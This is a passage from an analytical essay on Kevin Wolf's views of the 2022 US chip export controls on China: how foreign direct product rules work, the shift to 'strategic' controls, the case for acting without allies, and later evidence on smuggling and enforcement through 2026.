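| (g) | Russian and Belarusian military buyers | February 2022 |
| (h) | Advanced chips and computers | October 2022 |
| (i) | Supercomputers in China | October 2022 |
| (j) | Iran | February 2023 |
| (k) | Chipmaking equipment | December 2024 |
| (l) | AI model weights | January 2025 |

Wolf's count of ten is right if the Huawei rule and the rule for the 28 organisations count separately. On the same basis there were nine in October 2022, but the alert's history of the rules lists only seven: one traditional version, one for Huawei, two for Russia and Belarus, and three for China. It leaves out the satellite and military versions, both of which Wolf had created.

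By October 2026 there were 13 such rules. BIS has also widened some of the older ones. Since November 2023, the advanced computing rule has covered many destinations besides China, as well as companies headquartered in China wherever they are. The rule's text has covered the whole world since January 2025, but BIS said in July 2026 that it was enforcing only the narrower version. In September 2025, BIS extended the rules on listed organisations to companies at least half owned by those organisations, and then suspended the extension. The US and Chinese governments have said the suspension will last until January 10, 2027.

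### How long can these rules work?

Wolf worries mainly that companies can escape foreign direct product rules. A rule applies only while a foreign manufacturer uses American technology, software or equipment. If the manufacturer replaces these with foreign alternatives, its products are no longer subject to the EAR, and an American supplier loses a customer. Wolf told the Senate that the rules would have "a short shelf-life" for most foreign-made items, and that the government should therefore use them sparingly.

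Wolf told ChinaTalk that replacing American inputs could take many years for some products and a night for others, and that the rules would work well in the short and medium term because so many chipmakers used American tools. The Shenzhen company could free its design from US control by switching to foreign design software, if it could find any good enough, but it would still need a foundry without American equipment to make the chips. The rule on advanced chips should therefore stay effective much longer than a rule on a product like hard drives, which more companies know how to make.

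In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security made the rules harder for toolmakers to escape by adding two rules on chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to Hamamoto, one chip from a factory with the relevant American technology can now be enough to bring the whole machine containing it under the rule for organisations linked to advanced chip production. A toolmaker that wants to avoid US law therefore has to replace its chips as well as its own American technology. The change also gives toolmakers another reason to try to avoid US law.

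BIS exempted shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, by companies based there. The exemption removes much of the incentive for the leading Japanese and Dutch toolmakers to drop American suppliers, but it also means the rules do not stop those toolmakers' sales from their home countries.

Wolf also doubted that the technique could work for AI software, data sets or algorithms, because he saw no American "chokepoint" there. In January 2025 BIS tried something similar with a rule on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Weights are a better target than algorithms because training a leading model takes a great many advanced chips, which are made with American technology, while writing down an algorithm may take only a laptop. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so it remains untested. The rule was still in the regulations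 as of October 2026.

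## What did Wolf think was new, and how has his assessment held up?

Wolf thought the October 2022 rules changed the purpose of US export controls. Akin Gump's *ChinaTalk Podcast Features Kevin Wolf on New Tech Export Controls* (2022) quotes him calling them a "fundamental shift in the definition of national security". Since the 1990s, Washington and its allies had mostly controlled goods with a direct link to a weapon. Now the US government was acting alone and trying to hold back whole industries that the Chinese military might draw on.

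### From weapons to the supply chain

Wolf calls the older kind of control "classical". It covers weapons and items with an identifiable link to making or using them, such as a radiation-hardened chip for a missile. Four groups of governments, known as the multilateral regimes, agree on lists of these items, and each member enforces the lists under its own law. One of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and covers conventional weapons and related "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

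A "strategic" control reaches further back in the supply chain. Wolf summarises the result as the United States now controlling "the thing to make the thing to make the thing". He told the US-China commission in 2024 that he explains this to foreign audiences by starting with a missile and working backwards. Engineers who want to modernise the missile need a supercomputer to design it, the supercomputer needs advanced chips, and a factory needs special machines to make those chips. The machines need parts and servicing. BIS put a control on every step, including servicing by Americans.

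Almost everything in this chain is an ordinary commercial product. The United States had for decades banned exports to China of anything designed or modified for military or space use, however simple. It also already restricted other goods if the exporter knew they would go into missiles or weapons of mass destruction. The October 2022 rules therefore mattered mainly for civilian goods with apparently civilian buyers. Wolf told the Senate that these rules differed from most earlier controls because the United States imposed them alone, aimed them at one country, meant them to limit what the Chinese economy could do in these fields, and applied them to commercial items several stages away from any weapon.

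Each of these features had some precedent. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used export controls to contain the Soviet Union economically as well as militarily. Wolf acknowledges in a footnote that the United States occasionally imposed unilateral strategic controls after that, particularly on satellites. In early 2022, the United States and its allies cut Russian industry off from commercial chips and aircraft parts. His claim holds for the combination of features, since Washington had not previously tried to hold back several Chinese industries at once without its allies.

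Wolf traces the policy to a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the rules. Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that for advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". In the ChinaTalk interview, Wolf called the speech "transformational". Congress had told the government in 2018 to control important new technologies, but had not defined national security for cases with no direct link to a weapon. Wolf thought neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had given a clear definition until Sullivan's speech.

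Wolf also says the administration decided that China's ability to make these products was a threat in itself, whoever used them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) wrote that the ability to make such chips inside China would be contrary to US interests, but it also described its aim more narrowly, as limiting chip production "for uses that are contrary" to those interests. Wolf's reading fits how the rules worked, because BIS presumed denial for most license applications even when the buyer was plainly civilian.

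### Why did BIS not ask for comments first?

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that older controls miss. Advanced chips and the tools to make them seem to fit that description well, but BIS said it would not use the section because the need was urgent and the section would require a comment period. Wolf gave the Senate the same explanation, but said the new rules were in substance "precisely the kind of controls" that people had discussed when Congress was writing the law.

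The statute supports him. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the process for identifying a technology to include notice and comment. It also allows "interim controls", such as telling a company that it needs a licence, but only for technology identified through that process, so they were not an obvious way to avoid notice and comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead used its general powers under the same Act. It cited two exemptions from the usual duty to consult, one in the Act itself and one for military and foreign affairs functions.

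Its choice also meant that BIS took on neither of the tasks that follow when the government identifies a technology under section 1758. Under that section, the Secretary of State must propose that the relevant multilateral regime control the technology. If the regime has not adopted the control after three years, the agency may review whether it should continue unilaterally. In 2022, BIS said only that it would replace its new chip control with a multilateral one if a regime adopted one. Adoption was unlikely while Russia belonged to Wassenaar and could block new entries.

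Wolf suspected that BIS moved so quickly to prevent stockpiling, but he called the immediate start "awkward" because companies had no time to work out how the rules would affect their supply chains. He told the Senate that whether BIS should have published a proposal first was a separate discussion.

The risk of stockpiling justifies BIS's decision to skip a comment period better than urgency does. The White House had been discussing equipment controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden took office, so this was hardly a sudden emergency. But companies could have shipped machines to China during a comment period, and BIS could not have recalled them. Because it skipped the comment period, BIS later had to fix problems that commenters might have caught, such as its failure to explain what "servicing" meant.

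### Security or economic advantage?

Schneider, the ChinaTalk host, asked whether America simply wanted a long-term economic edge. Wolf replied that nothing in the rules indicated this.

Wolf told the commission that most people from other countries whom he met at export control conferences saw no security reason for the rules. Their comments included "What is the relationship between 128 layer NAND and a nuclear weapon?" and "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Most assumed that Washington was trying to help particular American companies, while others suspected that it wanted bargaining power over China. Wolf said that, as a lawyer for many US companies, he could confirm that the first theory was "decidedly not true".

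Wolf's clients know what the rules cost them, but not necessarily why officials wrote them. The list of companies that lost business is better evidence of the motive. According to Rasser and Wolf, the tool controls mainly restricted two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands remained free to develop substitutes. A government that mainly wanted to enrich its toolmakers is unlikely to have started by restricting them. Wolf also met people abroad who understood the security argument but kept quiet because the American rules gave their own countries' companies an advantage.

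Some critics at home also expected American companies to suffer. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), which came out on the day of Sullivan's speech, argued that limits on sales of older equipment would hurt American firms and might do little damage to Chinese innovation. If this objection to the policy's effects is right, the theory of commercial favouritism is less plausible.

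But Wolf separates security from economics too neatly in the interview. Two months later, he and Rasser wrote that Biden officials needed to persuade allies that a "world-class domestic semiconductor industry" in China was against their strategic interest. Holding back a rival's industry is an economic aim, even if the reason for it is military. Sullivan said in April 2023 that the controls would stay "narrowly focused" on technology that could tilt the military balance. That description is hard to reconcile with a control on American parts for Chinese machines that make very old kinds of chips. The foreign sceptics were right that the policy targeted an industry, though probably wrong about whom it was meant to enrich.

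They have a better case against the Trump administration's later decision to take a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales. That decision is weak evidence of what Biden's officials wanted in 2022, but it makes Wolf's case harder to argue abroad. He thinks no ally will adopt a control just to help American industry.

### The case for acting alone

In their December 2022 article, Rasser and Wolf argued that the administration was right not to wait for its allies. American, Japanese and Dutch companies supplied 90% of the world's equipment for making advanced chips, so the three governments could largely cut China off if they agreed. But nearly two years of talks had not produced a deal. The Dutch government thought the threat too indirect, and its companies had a lot of Chinese business to lose. Japan was more sympathetic but had no reason to move unless the Dutch did. By restricting American companies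 first, Washington showed that it had "skin in the game". Nvidia had also just released the H100, a much better chip than the A100, and waiting would have let Chinese companies buy it.

One of two arguments for waiting that Rasser and Wolf considered was that the computing power used to train a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months, so the United States might have more leverage later. They replied that such trends are hard to forecast and that researchers were working on methods that need less computing power. If those methods succeed, it makes sense to use the leverage early, but chip controls will also achieve less.

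The other argument was that controls would push China to build its own industry. They accepted that the controls would make Beijing want this more, but doubted that spending more money would achieve it. China had fallen well short of the targets it set in 2015, and it lacked tools, components and skilled people.

Besides the risk of Japanese and Dutch substitutes, the article admits several other gaps in the rules:

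- BIS had not controlled tools made specifically for advanced memory chips.
- Engineers who were not US persons could go on servicing machines in Chinese factories.
- Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad, as long as the provider didn't know it was for weapons of mass destruction.
- China might respond by cornering the market for older chips, which cars and some weapons use.

Governments later closed some of these gaps. Japan and the Netherlands each imposed controls on certain chipmaking tools in the summer of 2023, roughly in line with the late 2022 forecast by Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, that a deal could take up to nine months. The timing doesn't prove that the United States persuaded them by acting first, but talks had failed for much longer before it acted. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its own equipment controls in December 2024 but did not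 act on remote access to computing power until November 2026.

### Effective at first, then weaker

Wolf made his main prediction two days after the rules came out. He said they would "absolutely" work in the short term, but that over a much longer period foreign companies would fill the gap unless their own governments imposed the same controls. He calls a control effective if it stops or hinders China from getting the item from any source.

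He also worries about the effect on American suppliers. High-tech companies sometimes spend 20 to 40% of their income on research, he told ChinaTalk, and they need foreign sales to pay for it. A Japanese company that takes over an American competitor's Chinese customers also gets the money to develop a better machine. Wolf calls a control with this result "counterproductive". He notes that the Export Control Reform Act's statement of policy similarly describes unilateral controls as generally less effective than multilateral ones.

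Early evidence supported the first half of his prediction. Rasser and Wolf reported that ASML, the Dutch lithography company, and Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, took US persons off affected work soon after the announcement. ASM International, another Dutch company, expected the US rules to reduce its Chinese sales by 40%. China accounted for about 16% of its revenue of roughly $1.7 billion, so the expected loss was about $110 million a year.

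By May 2024, Wolf expected the tool-specific controls shared by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to be "quite effective" at delaying advanced chip production in China, although they had only started to have an effect in 2023. He also thought the foreign direct product rules were working for the time being.

Wolf was much more pessimistic about the US-only controls on end uses, end users and services. He thought they had been disruptive and would work for a while, but were "quickly becoming ineffective". No other country restricted unlisted goods for advanced Chinese chip factories, applied the American Entity List to its own exports, or stopped its citizens from servicing machines in those factories.

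Wolf said that this conclusion did not require any economic data, but foreign law alone is not enough to support it. Without a Japanese law, a Japanese company may legally replace an American supplier, but it may still lack the right product or enough engineers. Wolf thought the foreign direct product rules, which are also US-only, were still working because American equipment was hard to replace. How long a unilateral control remains effective therefore depends on the product as well as on foreign law.

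Wolf told ChinaTalk that in his legal practice he saw foreign companies doing things that American ones could not, but he did not say how much business had moved. The government may not have known either. Wolf told the commission that BIS lacked the resources to properly evaluate most of its controls.

### Wolf's proposal for the allies

Most allied governments could not simply copy the American rules, because their laws are largely limited to classical controls. Wolf wants close allies to form a new regime, without Russia, alongside the four existing ones. Its members would agree on strategic controls and on controls for human rights reasons. He also wants a special envoy to work on this full time.

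His precedent is the screening of foreign investment. In 2017, 11 EU countries had a screening system. That number grew after Congress told the administration to encourage allies to adopt them, and by early 2023, 25 of the 27 members had one or were setting one up. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because a country that adopts these export controls may face retaliation and lose sales in one of its companies' biggest markets, whereas blocking a Chinese takeover loses it one investment.

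By 2024, a looser arrangement had begun to form. Britain, France, Spain and Japan separately adopted controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. Wassenaar members would probably have agreed to these controls if Russia had not opposed them. Wolf called their adoption a victory for BIS, but these were controls on listed items and technology, so they did not close the gaps that worried him most.

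### The evidence since 2024

The controls have not frozen Chinese chipmaking at the level BIS chose. Rasser and Wolf had said the main goal of the restriction on US persons was to keep Chinese logic chips from reaching 16/14 nanometres or below. By 2023, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometre processors for Huawei phones. The controls failed by that standard, but this does not show that Wolf was right about why controls erode, because a factory can make such chips with machines it bought before the rules, without any new foreign supplier filling a gap. A better test would compare China's output with what it would have been without the controls, which Wolf did not estimate.

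The more modest claim, that controls buy time, has held up better. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. It recommended combining targeted restrictions with investment in American innovation. Wolf had said much the same in 2022, when he warned that you can't "export-control yourself into a healthy economy".

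There is now better evidence about smuggling. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators from both parties also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

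In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was doing so. He had an obvious interest in denying both smuggling and Nvidia's part in it, so his admission that smuggling happens is more persuasive than his defence of the company. He gave no figure in these statements for how many chips had reached China.

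Smuggling is a different problem from the one Wolf predicted, which was that foreign companies would legally sell China their own alternatives. Smugglers bring in the American-designed chips that BIS put on its list, and they can do this even if every ally has the same law. If anything, smuggling suggests that Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips enough to take risks for them, so domestic and other foreign chips have not fully replaced them.

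Wolf did foresee this problem. When Schneider asked in 2022 about people smuggling tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, Wolf agreed that enforcement would be "really, really difficult". He recommended cooperation with allies, severe penalties and more trained investigators. He later told Congress that new rules are "wildly less effective" without good data analysis and enforcement. Huang now says that no company can stop smuggling alone. This supports Wolf's case for more government resources, though it also suits Huang to share the responsibility.

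Politicians and analysts dispute how hard the government has tried to enforce the controls. In July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, demanded records on what she called the administration's failure to enforce the AI chip controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China could exploit. If these critics are right, some of the leakage comes from weak enforcement and would not show that the controls were bound to fail.

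Changes in policy make Wolf's prediction harder to test. If a Chinese company receives H200 chips under a licence that BIS granted after January 2026, the control has not eroded, because the US government chose to allow the sale. Such sales may also reduce Chinese demand for domestic chips, so a slowdown in China's chip industry would not necessarily mean that the 2022 rules had worked.

BIS has also narrowed the control that Wolf expected to fail, by exempting Americans who work for companies based in certain allied countries. This fits his argument that restricting only Americans would achieve little for long, but it means nobody can observe how quickly the original restriction would have lost its effect.
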